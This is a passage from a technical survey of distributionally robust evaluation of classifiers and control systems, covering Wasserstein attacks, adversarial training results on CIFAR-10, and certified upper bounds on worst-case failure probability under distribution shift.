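Bai and colleagues needed at most 1.5 seconds to calculate their bounds for 100 images, while AutoAttack took 3 to 40 minutes, depending on the network. But the error in their formula is negligible only when δ is small, and the calculation doesn't show whether δ is small enough. At a W∞ radius of 8/255, the supposed upper bound on the failure rate for some networks was lower than the rate AutoAttack had already produced.

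The proof also assumes that the distributions of correct inputs and of failures each barely change anywhere in the neighbourhood. This is roughly the same as assuming that small attacks rarely succeed, which is usually what a tester wants to find out. The estimate is useful for screening many networks quickly, but not for certifying them.

### A price instead of a radius

Sinha and colleagues avoid dividing a budget between inputs by charging a price γ for movement. In their main version, the price applies to the squared Euclidean distance. Each input x0 then becomes a separate problem, which is to find the x that maximises

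loss(x) − γ‖x − x0‖²

Let φ(x0) be this maximum. For most losses, gradient ascent may stop at a point that is not the highest. But suppose the loss is smooth, meaning its gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance. If γ is greater than L, subtracting the penalty curves the objective downwards more than the loss can curve it upwards, so the objective has a single peak and gradient ascent reaches it.

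The one-dimensional loss x² has L = 2. If the input starts at 1 and γ = 3, the highest value of x² − 3(x − 1)² is 1.5, at x = 1.5. If γ = 0.5, there is no highest value, because the loss grows faster than the penalty as x goes to infinity.

To train a network, Sinha and colleagues draw an example, take 15 steps of gradient ascent to find its altered version, and adjust the network's weights to lower the loss on that version. This takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other forms of adversarial training.

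The method also gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. With high probability, the average loss under every distribution within a W2 radius δ of P0 is at most

γδ² + (average of φ over the training examples) + a statistical error term

This is the dual problem with a loss in place of failure, so any γ gives a valid bound. The bound is tightest at the radius the altered training examples reached. In the one-dimensional example, the input moves by 0.5, and the bound at that radius is 3 × 0.25 + 1.5 = 2.25, which equals the loss at the new position. At a radius of 1, the same γ gives a bound of 4.5, while the true worst-case loss is 4.

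A bound on the loss also limits the failure probability. Cross-entropy is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. When the classifier is wrong, that probability is at most ½, so the loss is at least 0.69. A worst-case average loss of 0.1 therefore means that p* is at most 0.1/0.69, or about 14%.

The statistical error term is a serious weakness. It grows with the network's complexity, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that it may be too large for security-critical uses. They omit it from the graphs comparing their certificate with actual losses. Applying the bound to a set of test images removes the term, but the guarantee then covers only distributions near that set, not those near P0.

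The method also needs smooth losses, which rules out ReLU networks, although builders can replace ReLUs with similar smooth units. The penalty for moving data points must also be high, which means a small radius. On handwritten digits, the penalty was high enough to give a single peak for 98% of the training images. The trained network resisted small attacks better than networks trained by other methods, and all of them classified at least 99% of unaltered test images correctly. When Sinha and colleagues halved the penalty, the guarantee no longer held for over 10% of the images. Their networks did worse than the alternatives against large attacks.

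One of their experiments tested a changed environment rather than an attack. They trained a program to balance a pole on a simulated moving cart, shifting the states in an unfavourable direction during training. This robust program and a regular one both balanced the original pole for about 400 steps, the maximum. When the pole was twice as heavy, the regular program lasted 150 steps on average and the robust one 334. With gravity five times as strong, the regular program lasted 190 steps and the robust one 399.

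### Learning the transport plan

These attacks alter the images in a given sample, so altering a new image requires running the search again. In *Flow-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023) train a second neural network to carry out the transport plan, moving any input through a sequence of learned steps to its place in a bad distribution. Training balances a high average loss against a penalty on the squared W2 distance, much like the penalty method. The trained network can then turn any number of new draws from P0 into inputs from the bad distribution.

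The worst distribution around a finite sample is usually discrete, with all its probability on a limited number of points. Xu and colleagues want a continuous one, partly because a detector built from a discrete distribution is undefined at any other point. Computing the discrete distribution can also be slow, because the number of variables in the usual formulation grows with the square of the sample size, reaching about 25 million for 5,000 images.

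This approach could help engineers plan power networks. They have limited records of past conditions, and a search near those records might reveal an unseen situation that would cause a catastrophic failure. As with any attack, if the distribution produced by the learned plan lies within the chosen radius, the failure probability it achieves is only a lower bound on p*.

### Training against a shared budget

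A fixed penalty for moving the data corresponds to some radius, but nobody can choose that radius in advance, and it changes as the network learns. *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2025), by several of the researchers behind the gradient attack, presents a training method that starts from the radius. It adapts TRADES, an established form of adversarial training that lowers the loss on ordinary images and penalizes the network if its answers change when an attacker alters the images. The new version finds these altered images with a W2 attack instead of a fixed-size one.

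A shared budget complicates training because networks learn from small batches of images, and each batch's share depends on the gradients of all the other images. Recalculating every gradient after each update would take far too long, so Bai and colleagues estimate Υ from a random tenth of the training images and give each batch a radius proportional to its own Υ.

They applied this method to five CIFAR-10 networks that already resisted fixed-size attacks, training each for at most 20 more passes through the original images. The table shows failure rates before and after this training, using the best set-up for each network and a radius of 8/255 for both attacks.

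| Data used to train the original network | Unaltered images | W∞ attack | W2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only (TRADES) | 15.1% → 16.3% | 43.0% → 40.0% | 57.0% → 49.5% |
| CIFAR-10 only (newer method) | 13.5% → 14.6% | 39.9% → 37.9% | 56.2% → 46.6% |
| Extra photographs | 10.5% → 14.1% | 33.6% → 36.6% | 49.0% → 47.9% |
| 20 million generated images | 7.8% → 11.1% | 29.1% → 31.3% | 46.8% → 42.0% |
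| 20 million generated images (second network) | 7.6% → 8.6% | 29.4% → 30.8% | 47.9% → 44.1% |

The W2 failure rate fell for all five networks, but every network made more errors on unaltered images. The three trained on extra data also became more vulnerable to fixed-size attacks. Bai and colleagues suggest that avoiding this might require training from scratch against both attacks, which would take much more computation. The set-up also affected the result, as retraining all layers of the fourth network with a higher learning rate raised its W2 failure rate to 81%.

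The smaller gains are uncertain because the tests used attacks of only 20 steps, the same number as in training. In the 2023 experiments, a 50-step W2 attack made the network trained with extra photographs fail on 51.5% of images, compared with 49.0% for the 20-step attack before the additional training. This difference of 2.5 percentage points is larger than the network's improvement of 1.2 points, so a stronger attack might reduce or even reverse the gain.

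### Overfitting to attacked images

Adversarial training has another problem, robust overfitting. After a certain point, a network keeps improving on attacked training images but gets worse on attacked test images. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, found that training against a Wasserstein budget does not prevent this. They attribute much of the overfitting to statistical error, the difference between the training sample and the distribution it came from.

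Their remedy lets the adversary reweight the images as well as alter them. The adversary first moves the images within a Wasserstein radius, then can change how much each one counts, within a limit on the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The algorithm does this by attacking each batch and then giving more weight to the images with the highest loss. Combining both steps can account for an unlucky sample in which difficult images were too rare.

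They trained networks of a common design on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the training data, then attacked them with perturbations of size 8/255. The table shows the failure rates, and its third and fourth columns give the rates under a 10-step attack.

| Trained against | Unaltered images | Attack, best point in training | Attack, end of training | AutoAttack, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
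| Fixed-size attacks | 15.2% | 47.1% | 54.8% | 58.4% |
| Wasserstein budget | 16.1% | 46.8% | 53.4% | 57.2% |
| Wasserstein and Kullback-Leibler budgets | 16.7% | 48.1% | 51.4% | 55.9% |

Compared with the Wasserstein budget alone, adding the second budget lowered the final failure rate under AutoAttack by 1.3 percentage points. It also raised the failure rate on unaltered images by 0.6 points and took slightly more computing time. On CIFAR-100, the final failure rate under the 10-step attack fell from 77.9% to 76.9%.

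But stopping early works better than running either method to the end of training. At its best point, the network trained against the Wasserstein budget alone failed on 46.8% of attacked images, a lower rate than the new method reached at any point. Someone who sets aside some images to decide when to stop could get most of this benefit without a second budget. The new method is more useful when training has to run for a fixed time.

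All these tests used fixed-size attacks, so they do not show how the networks would do against an attacker with a shared budget. In one comparison, a weaker attack was again misleading. An earlier method that also reweights images failed less often than Wasserstein training under a 200-step attack (54.7% compared with 55.4%), but more often under the stronger AutoAttack (58.0% compared with 57.2%).

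Liu and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, the training loss is very likely to be an upper bound on the loss on new images under attack. The amount needed depends on how many small balls it takes to cover all possible images. They argue that this number is manageable because photographs vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests. But with 50,000 images, their usual Kullback-Leibler limit of 0.1 and an extra training radius of 8/255, the theorem gives no useful bound unless about 900 balls are enough. All the images in one ball would have to agree to within 8/255 in every pixel value, and CIFAR-10 photographs vary much more than that.

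## Upper bounds that hold for every nearby distribution

Training against attacks lowers the failure rates that known attacks achieve, but only a certificate, a proven upper bound for the whole neighbourhood, can rule out a higher failure rate from a stronger attack.

The exact formula for p* requires each input's distance to the failure set. Practical certificates use less information, such as a limit on how fast a safety score can change, but they give a higher bound. Most of them also use samples from P0 instead of P0 itself, so they hold only with a stated confidence. At 99.9% confidence, at most one calculation in a thousand produces a bound that is too low.

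### Safety margins

Many engineered systems have a score that measures how far they are from failing. For a racing car, the score H(x) could be the car's smallest distance from the edge of the track during a run with disturbances x, with negative values if it leaves the track. Suppose that changing x by a distance u changes the score by at most Lu. The number L is called a Lipschitz constant. If a run fails after its disturbances change by at most ε, its score before the change must have been below Lε. So for every P within W∞ distance ε of P0,

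P(E) ≤ P0(H < Lε)

Testers can estimate the right side by drawing inputs from P0 and counting scores below the raised threshold. They don't need to find any failures or calculate any distances.

The bound's accuracy depends on the value used for L. In the example where a standard normal input x causes failure at 4 or more, the score 4 − x changes by exactly 1 per unit of input. With L = 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound equals the exact worst case, 0.0048%. If the testers can only prove that L is at most 10, they have to count every input above 3 as a failure, and the bound rises to 0.135%, 28 times too high. If they assume an L that is too low, the true worst case may exceed the bound.

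*Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* uses this margin to decide how long a vehicle may follow a fast controller before a cautious backup controller takes over. Each input is a whole sequence of disturbances, such as turbulence and errors in sensing obstacles. At each decision, the safety filter takes these steps:

1. List candidate times for the switch to the backup controller (10 to 50 of them in the experiments).
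2. For each candidate, draw many sequences of disturbances from P0 and simulate the vehicle's path under each.
3. Count the paths with a score of at most Lε. A path scores well if it stays clear of obstacles and ends where the backup controller can keep the vehicle safe.
4. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the probability of a low-scoring path.
5. Choose the latest switching time whose bound is within the allowed failure probability, or keep the previous choice if there is none.

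The confidence bound has to allow for the number of candidates, because one of 50 could look safe by luck. With 1,000 simulated paths per candidate, none of them low-scoring, and a 10% chance of error overall, the bound is 0.6%, compared with 0.2% for a single candidate.

The guarantee covers only W∞ neighbourhoods, which exclude rare but large faults. The μ/R inequality extends it to W1 shifts of size μ by adding μ/ε to the allowed failure probability. For the racing car in the experiments, ε was 0.25 and the allowed failure probability was 10%, so a W1 shift of 0.01 would raise that probability to 14%.

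In simulations, the filter made all three vehicles safer. A simple vehicle steering around two obstacles was safe from 96% of 25 starting points, compared with 16% for an earlier filter that ignored random disturbances. The racing car completed 92% of 50 half laps with the filter and 76% without it, and an F-16 jet flying through a canyon survived 88% of 50 flights instead of 40%. The jet's 12% failure rate was still above the allowed 5%, but that limit applies to each decision separately, not to a whole flight, and nobody had verified the jet's backup controller.

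No one had proved the values of L either. The researchers set L to 2 for the car, based on 100 recorded laps, and to 50 for the jet. The tests of the simple vehicle were also milder than the worst case, because they shifted the disturbances in random directions.

### Adding noise to the input

Proven Lipschitz constants for deep networks tend to be extremely large, which makes margin bounds useless for them. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, avoid this problem by adding random noise to each image before classifying it. Their method works with any network, whereas the certificate of Sinha and colleagues needs a smooth loss.

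With normal noise of standard deviation σ, each image x becomes the centre of a cloud of noisy images. The probability of an error on x is the share of its cloud that the network misclassifies. If x moves a short distance, most of the new cloud overlaps the old one, so this share cannot change much. The largest possible change is the total variation distance between the two clouds, which is the greatest difference between the probabilities they give to any set. For a move of length u, it is

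ψ(u) = 2Φ(u/(2σ)) − 1

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function.

To get from one image to a whole distribution, take a transport plan that moves images an average distance of at most μ. The failure probability rises by at most the average of ψ(u) over the plan. The curve ψ flattens as u grows, so this average is at most ψ(μ), by Jensen's inequality. Hence, over the W1 neighbourhood of radius μ,

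p* ≤ p0 + 2Φ(μ/(2σ)) − 1

where p0 is the failure probability of the randomised classifier on unshifted inputs. The table gives the most that a shift can add to it, in percentage points.

| W1 radius μ | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15.9 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.25 | 38.3 | 19.7 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 68.3 | 38.3 | 19.7 |
| 1 | 95.4 | 68.3 | 38.3 |

More noise gives a flatter bound but a higher p0. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 28, over a hundred times the shift of 0.25 in the table. The network that Ford and colleagues trained with σ = 0.15 misclassified 22.5% of noisy test images. For such a network, the certificate would be about 36% at a W1 radius of 0.05 and about 49% at a radius of 0.1, before allowing for sampling error.

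Kumar and colleagues compared the certified accuracy of their randomised network on CIFAR-10 with the accuracy of an ordinary network under attack. The attack looked for the smallest change that would make the network misclassify each image, then applied only the changes below a certain length, which is close to the greedy plan for a W1 budget. The certified accuracy was far higher. The comparison favours the certificate less than it may seem to, because an ordinary network has no defence.

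The bound is loose for an accurate classifier because it allows for the largest possible effect of the noise on every image. Suppose the noise causes an error 1% of the time on every image. Among failure sets with this probability, a half-space's probability increases the most when the centre of the noise moves, so a move of length u can raise the error rate to at most Φ(u/σ − 2.33). An adversary with a W1 budget of 0.5σ would do best to move 15% of the images by 3.3σ each, which would add 12.5 percentage points to the failure probability, compared with the 19.7 allowed by the general bound.

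Randomisation also has practical drawbacks. The same image may get different answers when it is submitted more than once, and an attacker who can resubmit an image gets a new draw of the noise each time. The certificate limits the overall failure probability but doesn't guarantee that any single answer is correct.

A shift also cannot raise accuracy by more than ψ(μ). Kumar and colleagues apply this to "unlearnable" photographs, which their owners have altered slightly so that networks trained on them do badly on unaltered ones. Someone who has only the altered photographs can train with noise, measure accuracy on held-out ones, and subtract ψ(μ) to get a guaranteed accuracy on unaltered photographs. This defence worked in their tests, but the noise lowered accuracy substantially.

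### Shifts in colour

The noise can also change the colours of a whole image. To cover changes in lighting, Kumar and colleagues multiply all the red values in an image by one factor, the green values by another and the blue values by a third, then rescale the image so that its brightest value is 1. The ground distance depends on the logarithms of these factors, so doubling the red values moves the image a distance of at most 1, even though it may alter thousands of pixel values. The distance between two images is infinite if no such recolouring turns one into the other, so the neighbourhood contains only recoloured versions of the original images.

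Drawing the logarithms of the factors from a normal distribution gives the same bound as before, with σ now measuring the spread of the colour changes. But a different randomisation removes the effect of the shift altogether. The classifier picks one of the three colour channels at random, rescales it so that its highest value is 1, and sets the other two to zero. Recolouring multiplies a channel by a constant, and the rescaling undoes this. The classifier therefore receives the same randomised images before and after the shift, and p* equals p0 at every radius.

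With this method, Kumar and colleagues certified an accuracy of 87.1% on CIFAR-10, so p* is at most 12.9% for colour shifts of any size. For changes of hue, they rotated all the hues in an image by a random angle. Rotating them further makes no difference to the result, so the certified accuracy was 87.9% at every radius.

| Kind of shift | Randomisation | Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
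| Colour balance | one random channel | 87.1% at any radius |
| Hue | random rotation of all hues | 87.9% at any radius |
| Any change to the pixels | normal noise on every value | accuracy on noisy images minus ψ(μ) |

These guarantees hold because the classifier discards the information that the shift changes. This does little harm when the task is to tell aeroplanes from dogs, but a classifier for traffic lights could not work this way. The method also needs a formula for the shift. Kumar and colleagues point out that the distances they use may not suit more complicated shifts, such as changes in weather patterns or facial expressions.

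### Counting critical training examples

A bound on the adversarial risk also gives a bound on p*, through the μ/R inequality. Campi and colleagues obtain one using only the training examples. They start with support vector regression, which predicts a range for an unknown quantity y from known inputs u. The range is a band of half-width γ around a line (or a plane, if there are several inputs) with slope w and intercept b. A failure is a value of y outside the band. Training fits a narrow band, with a penalty for each example left outside it.

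An example is critical if some change of at most R can push it out of the band, or if one of the altered copies used in training lies exactly on the edge. For Euclidean changes to both u and y, testers can check for the first case with a simple formula. An example can leave the band if

|y − w·u − b| + R√(1 + ‖w‖²) > γ

The number of critical examples matters because the other examples don't affect the band. Suppose we train on N + 1 examples and one of them is not critical. Training without it would have given the same band, so it behaves like a new input that withstands the attack. So if an attack can push a new input out of a band trained on N examples, that input would have been critical had we included it in training. All N + 1 examples come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be critical. The average adversarial risk is therefore at most the expected number of critical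 examples divided by N + 1.

Campi and colleagues turn this average into upper and lower bounds that hold with high confidence for the one band that was actually trained. If s of N examples are critical and α is the allowed chance of error, their upper bound q is very close to the solution above s/N of

N q · C(N, s) q^s (1 − q)^(N − s) = α/2

where C(N, s) is the number of ways to choose s examples out of N. Without the factor Nq, the left side would be the chance of exactly s failures in N independent trials that each fail with probability q.

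With 1,000 examples and 99.9% confidence, 5 critical examples give an upper bound of 2.1%, 20 give 4.5% and 50 give 8.5%. The lower bound for 20 is about 0.7%. A separate test on 1,000 new examples, 20 of which could be pushed out, would give an upper bound of about 3.8%. Reusing the training data therefore raises the upper bound by less than one percentage point here and avoids the need for 1,000 new examples. Most of the upper bound in the experiment with random points in a disc came from this kind of count.

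Users can also make the band more robust by training on altered copies of each example. They can practically use only a limited number of copies, but the count covers every change of size R, so the bound also holds for attacks left out of training. Users can also test a band against larger attacks than they trained it for. The examples must be independent draws from P0, but P0 can be almost any distribution. The main restriction is on the system. Its training must be a suitable kind of optimisation problem, and testers must be able to tell exactly which examples an attack can make fail. For a neural network, finding those examples exactly is the NP-hard problem that attacks solve only approximately.

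### Paths of moving systems

Pantazis and Chong apply the same count to dynamical systems whose equations are unknown. They use recorded paths to estimate a separate region for each moment. Each path has 26 moments but counts as one example, which fails if the path is outside the region for that moment at any point. A path is critical if an allowed change can put it on or beyond the edge of a region. They then add μ/R to cover W1 shifts.

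They simulated a system with two state variables, using 1,000 paths for training and repeating the experiment five times. They then tested on 3,000 paths from a slightly different distribution, with starting points about 5% more spread out and centred 0.01 away in each direction, and similarly small changes to the disturbances along the way. They put the W1 distance between the two distributions at no more than 0.0243. The share of test paths that left their regions was below the theoretical limit for all three shapes they tried, which were balls, ellipsoids and zonotopes (symmetric shapes with flat sides).

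This is a weak test of the bound because the shift was mild and nobody chose it to cause failures. To keep the shift term, 0.0243/R, below 10%, the regions must withstand changes of at least 0.243 to a path, but the starting points have a spread of only about 0.3. Regions that large may give little information about where the system will be. Zonotopes fitted the paths more tightly than balls or ellipsoids but needed more paths to reach the same guarantee.

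### Sampling when the failure set is known

Sometimes engineers know both P0 and the failure set, as in a financial model they wrote themselves. The worst-case failure probability then has an exact formula, but its value can be so small that ordinary sampling takes too long. If p* is three in a million, ten million samples contain only about 30 relevant inputs.

Ahn and colleagues solve this with importance sampling, which draws most samples from the region that matters and gives each one a weight to correct for this. As in their result on failures far out in the tail, P0 is standard normal in n dimensions, E is closed and convex, and the neighbourhood is a W2 ball of radius δ. The algorithm has five steps:

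1. Find the point of E nearest to the origin, at distance r, and rotate the axes so that it lies on the first one.
2. Draw N samples. For each, draw a number y from the exponential distribution with mean 1, and draw the other n − 1 coordinates from the standard normal distribution.
3. For any candidate cut-off u, let a = r − u, which is where the inflated failure set begins. Give each sample the first coordinate a + y/a and the weight e^(−y²/(2a²) − a²/2)/(a√(2π)).
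4. Over the samples within distance u of E, add up the weight times the squared distance to E, and divide by N. Adjust u until the result equals δ².
5. With this u, add up the weights of the samples within distance u of E and divide by N. This is the estimate of p*.

Step 4 applies the budget equation, and step 5 measures the inflated failure set. Both use the same draws for every u, so the search for the cut-off needs no new samples.

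Convexity ensures that the samples cover the whole inflated set. A convex set whose nearest point is at distance r lies on the far side of a plane through that point, so inflating it by u never takes it past the plane at a, where the samples begin. If a system failed at values of 4 or more and also at −4 or less, its failure set would not be convex. The samples would then miss the negative side, and the estimate would be too low. Other normal distributions can be converted to the standard one, but the distances then refer to the converted coordinates.

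In one test, the failure set was a narrow two-dimensional wedge starting at distance r from the origin, and δ was 0.001. Each run used ten million samples. The error columns give the half-width of a 95% interval as a percentage of p*, and the last column compares the two methods after adjusting for importance sampling's longer running time.

| r | p* | Error, ordinary sampling | Error, importance sampling | Gain in efficiency |
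|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4 × 10⁻³ | 1.1% | 0.16% | 3.7 times |
| 3 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.0% | 0.13% | 45 times |
| 4 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.8% | 0.08% | 772 times |
| 5 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 20% | 0.04% | about 25,000 times |

The relative error falls as failure becomes rarer, and Ahn and colleagues prove that it approaches zero as r grows. They also estimated the chance of a large loss on a portfolio of options on five assets. For a worst-case probability of 4.4 × 10⁻⁶, their method had an error of 0.007%, compared with 3.4% for ordinary sampling. An older form of importance sampling was nearly as accurate in both tests, with an error of 0.07% in the hardest wedge example, but it has no comparable proof for these problems.

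The result estimates p* but does not certify an upper bound on it. The true p* is as likely to be above the estimate as below it, and the error margins come from a central limit theorem, which is exact only as the number of samples goes to infinity.

Testers could use the dual problem to get a certificate from the same kind of sampling. Any multiplier λ gives a valid upper bound, so they could take λ = 1/u² from a first run and estimate the average in the dual from a second. The weights in that average have a known maximum, so Hoeffding's inequality gives a strict confidence bound for a finite sample. For the last row of the table, ten million new samples would put the 99.9% upper bound about 0.1% above p*. But the certificate would hold only for the assumed P0, so neither number applies if the real centre of the neighbourhood is not normal.

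### Which systems each method can handle

| Method | What testers need | Guarantee | Largest test | Looseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety margin | a score, a proven L and samples from P0 | upper bound over W∞, with chosen confidence | simulated jet with 12 state variables | grows with the gap between the proven L and the score's real rate of change |
| Randomised input | labelled samples from P0 | upper bound over W1, with chosen confidence | 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 | none for some colour shifts, large for pixel changes unless σ is well above μ |
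| Critical training examples | independent training examples and an exact check of each | upper bound over W∞, or over W1 after adding μ/R | 1,000 paths with two state variables | less than a factor of 2 in the disc experiment |
| Importance sampling | a normal P0 and a known convex E | estimate over W2 | portfolio of options on five assets | sampling error of 0.2% or less |

A post office that uses a neural network to read digits can use few of these options. The network's failure set is unknown and certainly not convex, checking the training examples exactly is infeasible, and a proven L would probably be too large to help. The post office could still add noise, but the network would then misread more digits on ordinary days.

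The post office could also use an older kind of randomised certificate, which classifies many noisy copies of each image and takes a vote. It proves for single images that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. The share of test images that are misread or lack such a proof at size R, plus an allowance for sampling error, is an upper bound on AR(R). Adding μ/R extends this bound to W1 shifts. The older certificate takes far more computation than the method of Kumar and colleagues, which needs only one noisy copy per image. They estimate that certifying a whole distribution with their method takes about as much computation as certifying one image the older way.

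## Choosing the distance and the radius

Every certificate so far holds only for a chosen distance and radius. Some such choice is unavoidable because, as van Zyl notes in *Distributionally robust Expected Shortfall for convex payoffs* (2025), robustness to every possible change in a distribution is generally impossible. The choice matters most for rare events. In one of van Zyl's financial examples, the adversary can concentrate the entire allowed change on the worst 1% of outcomes. The average loss over those outcomes can then rise by ten times the W2 radius, so any error in the radius causes an error ten times as large in the worst-case loss.

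### Reweighting inputs or moving them

An Earth mover's distance limits how far inputs move, while an f-divergence limits how much their probabilities change. It averages, under P0, a function f of the ratio between an input's new probability and its old one. The function is convex, with f(1) = 0:

D_f(P, P0) = E0[f(P(X)/P0(X))]

With f(t) = t ln t, this is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If it must stay finite, the adversary can change how likely P0's inputs are but cannot add inputs that P0 rules out. In the earlier example on a line, where the system fails only at 3 and P0 never produces a 3, a W1 radius of 1 lets the adversary cause failure half the time, whereas under the Kullback-Leibler divergence p* is zero at every radius.

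If p0 is above zero, the adversary does best by multiplying the probability of every failing input by the same factor and shrinking all the other probabilities evenly. Uneven changes within either group would add to the divergence without adding failures. The divergence then depends only on the old and new failure probabilities:

kl(p, p0) = p ln(p/p0) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p0))

The worst case p* is the largest p for which kl(p, p0) ≤ δ. For the standard normal input, where values of 4 or more cause failure, p0 is 0.0032%, and a radius δ of 0.1 gives a p* of about 1.9%. The two terms of kl(p*, p0) are then 0.118 and −0.018. The adversary makes failing inputs almost 600 times as likely and all others about 2% less likely.

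The total variation distance is another f-divergence. It limits the change in the probability of any set, so P(E) can exceed p0 by at most δ. The adversary reaches this limit by taking δ of the probability from outside E and putting it inside, so

p* = min(1, p0 + δ)

Total variation is the Earth mover's distance when the ground distance between any two different inputs is 1, so moving probability to a distant input counts the same as moving it to a nearby one. A total variation neighbourhood can include distributions that give positive probability to failures that have zero probability under P0. Kuhn and colleagues note that most of the literature uses a restricted neighbourhood that excludes such distributions. In the restricted neighbourhood, if the failure probability p0 is zero under P0, the worst-case failure probability is also zero.

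Equal radii do not make these neighbourhoods comparable. A W1 radius is in the units of the input, a total variation radius is a probability, and a Kullback-Leibler radius is an average logarithm of probability ratios. Recording the input in thousandths of the old unit changes a W1 radius of 0.1 to 100 but leaves the other two unchanged. A fairer comparison uses the smallest radius for each neighbourhood that includes the same fault. The last two columns of the table show this comparison for the sensor that adds 0.1 to every reading.

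| Distance | p* at radius 0.1 | Smallest radius that includes the sensor fault | p* at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| W∞ | 0.0048% | 0.1 | 0.0048% |
| W2 | 0.66% | 0.1 | 0.66% |
| W1 | 5.1% | 0.1 | 5.1% |
| Kullback-Leibler | 1.9% | 0.005 | 0.17% |
| Total variation | 10% | 0.04 | 4.0% |

The fault itself raises the failure probability only to 0.0048%. The higher values come from other distributions that each neighbourhood includes along with it.

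Under reweighting, the worst-case error p* depends on the classifier only through its ordinary error p0, and it rises with p0 until it reaches 1. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) proves this for f-divergences in general. Choosing the classifier with the lowest p* therefore gives the same result as choosing the one with the lowest p0, as long as that p* is below 1. An Earth mover's distance can rank classifiers differently, because the worst case then also depends on how close the correctly classified inputs are to failure.

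Training against reweighted data does not avoid the problem. Hu and colleagues show that, for two-class classifiers, it leads to solutions that ordinary training could also reach with a steeper loss, which makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers.

Reweighting has the advantage of requiring no distances, only a bound on p0. After 3,000 tests without a failure, p0 is at most 0.1% with 95% confidence, so a Kullback-Leibler radius of 0.1 gives a p* of at most 3.7% with the same confidence. Reducing p0 further lowers p* only slowly, since even a p0 of one in a billion gives a p* of 0.68%. For the post office, such a bound covers a moderate increase in sevens written with a bar if P0 already includes some, but not a style of handwriting that nobody used before.

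### What counts as near

An Earth mover's distance can include new inputs, but which ones depends on the ground distance. Pixel distance often doesn't match people's judgments of which images are similar. For example, a 28×28-pixel image might contain a 1 that is 20 pixels tall and 3 wide. Moving the 1 sideways by two pixels switches 80 pixels between black and white, a root mean square change of √(80/784) = 0.32. Adding a stroke of 20 pixels at the top turns the 1 into a 7, but the change is only 0.16, half as large.

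*Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2019) describes a case in which the distance leaves out the shift that matters. A network is trained to tell cows from camels on pictures in which most cows stand on green pasture and most camels in deserts. It learns to classify mainly by background and fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches. Arjovsky points out that beaches are far from grass in pixel distance. If the background fills three quarters of the picture and its values change by 0.3, the root mean square change is 0.3 × √0.75 = 0.26, compared with about 0.06 for the speckle that made the digit networks of Szegedy and colleagues fail on every image.

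A W1 neighbourhood of radius 0.06 includes distributions in which 23% of the pictures have a new background, since 0.23 × 0.26 ≈ 0.06. But if the network is as vulnerable to speckle as those digit networks, p* is 100% at this radius. It would be 100% even if the network recognised every cow on a beach, so the operators can't learn from it how well the network handles beaches.

The worst-case failure probability p* is also a poor estimate when the shift only reweights pictures already in P0. Suppose that beaches make up 10% of the cow pictures in P0 and later make up 90%. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions is kl(0.9, 0.1) = 1.76. If the classifier gets 5% of cows on beaches wrong and 0.56% of the others, its failure probability on cows rises from 1% to 4.6%. But p* at a radius of 1.76 is 53%, because the neighbourhood also includes distributions that put more weight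 on exactly the pictures the classifier gets wrong. Arjovsky calls such neighbourhoods too wide for this reason.

We can narrow the neighbourhood by letting only the shares of the backgrounds change. The worst case is then 5%, the failure probability on beaches. Hu and colleagues also recommend making assumptions about the structure of the shift. Narrowing the neighbourhood this way works only if someone has thought of beaches beforehand and P0 includes enough pictures of them to measure the failure rate.

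Another remedy is to change the ground distance. The distance that Kumar and colleagues used for colour shifts is small for recolouring and infinite for every other change, which is suitable when the kind of shift is known. For less regular shifts, testers could measure the distance between features that a second network computes from each image. A cow on a beach might then be close to a cow on grass. But the second network may have adversarial examples of its own, so two images that look quite different to people can have nearly identical features.

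Arjovsky prefers not to use a distance between inputs. He looks for features, such as an animal's shape, whose relationship to the correct label stays the same in every environment. Suppose that, for every value of the features, the classifier fails with probability at most a on the training distribution, and that the label probabilities given the features differ between environments by at most b in total variation. Then the failure probability is at most a + b in every environment. With a = 1% and b = 2%, it is at most 3%, regardless of the backgrounds or how much the pixels change.

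Nobody can check b in unseen environments. Arjovsky's method compares several training environments, for instance one country where 80% of the cows are on grass and another where 90% are. The change in this share shows that the background is an unreliable predictor. He then studies what further assumptions ensure that a relationship that is stable in a few environments is stable in all of them.

### A radius for sampling error

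The best-developed theory for choosing a radius concerns sampling error. A neighbourhood centred on N samples has to be large enough to contain P0 with high probability. Kuhn and colleagues give a result by Fournier and Guillin for inputs with d numerical values and light tails. For d above 2 and large N, the neighbourhood contains P0 with probability at least 1 − η if its radius is

(ln(c₁/η)/(c₂N))^(1/d)

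where c₁ and c₂ depend on d and on the tails of P0, but not on N. For a single number, the exponent is ½ instead.

| Values per input | Extra data needed to halve the radius |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times as much |
| 10 | 1,024 times as much |
| 784 (a small digit image) | about 10²³⁶ times as much |

A better proof can't improve this rate much in general, and the rate makes the method useless for images unless the problem has more structure. For linear prediction models, for example, only the inputs' projection onto one direction matters, so quadrupling the data is enough to halve the radius in any number of dimensions.

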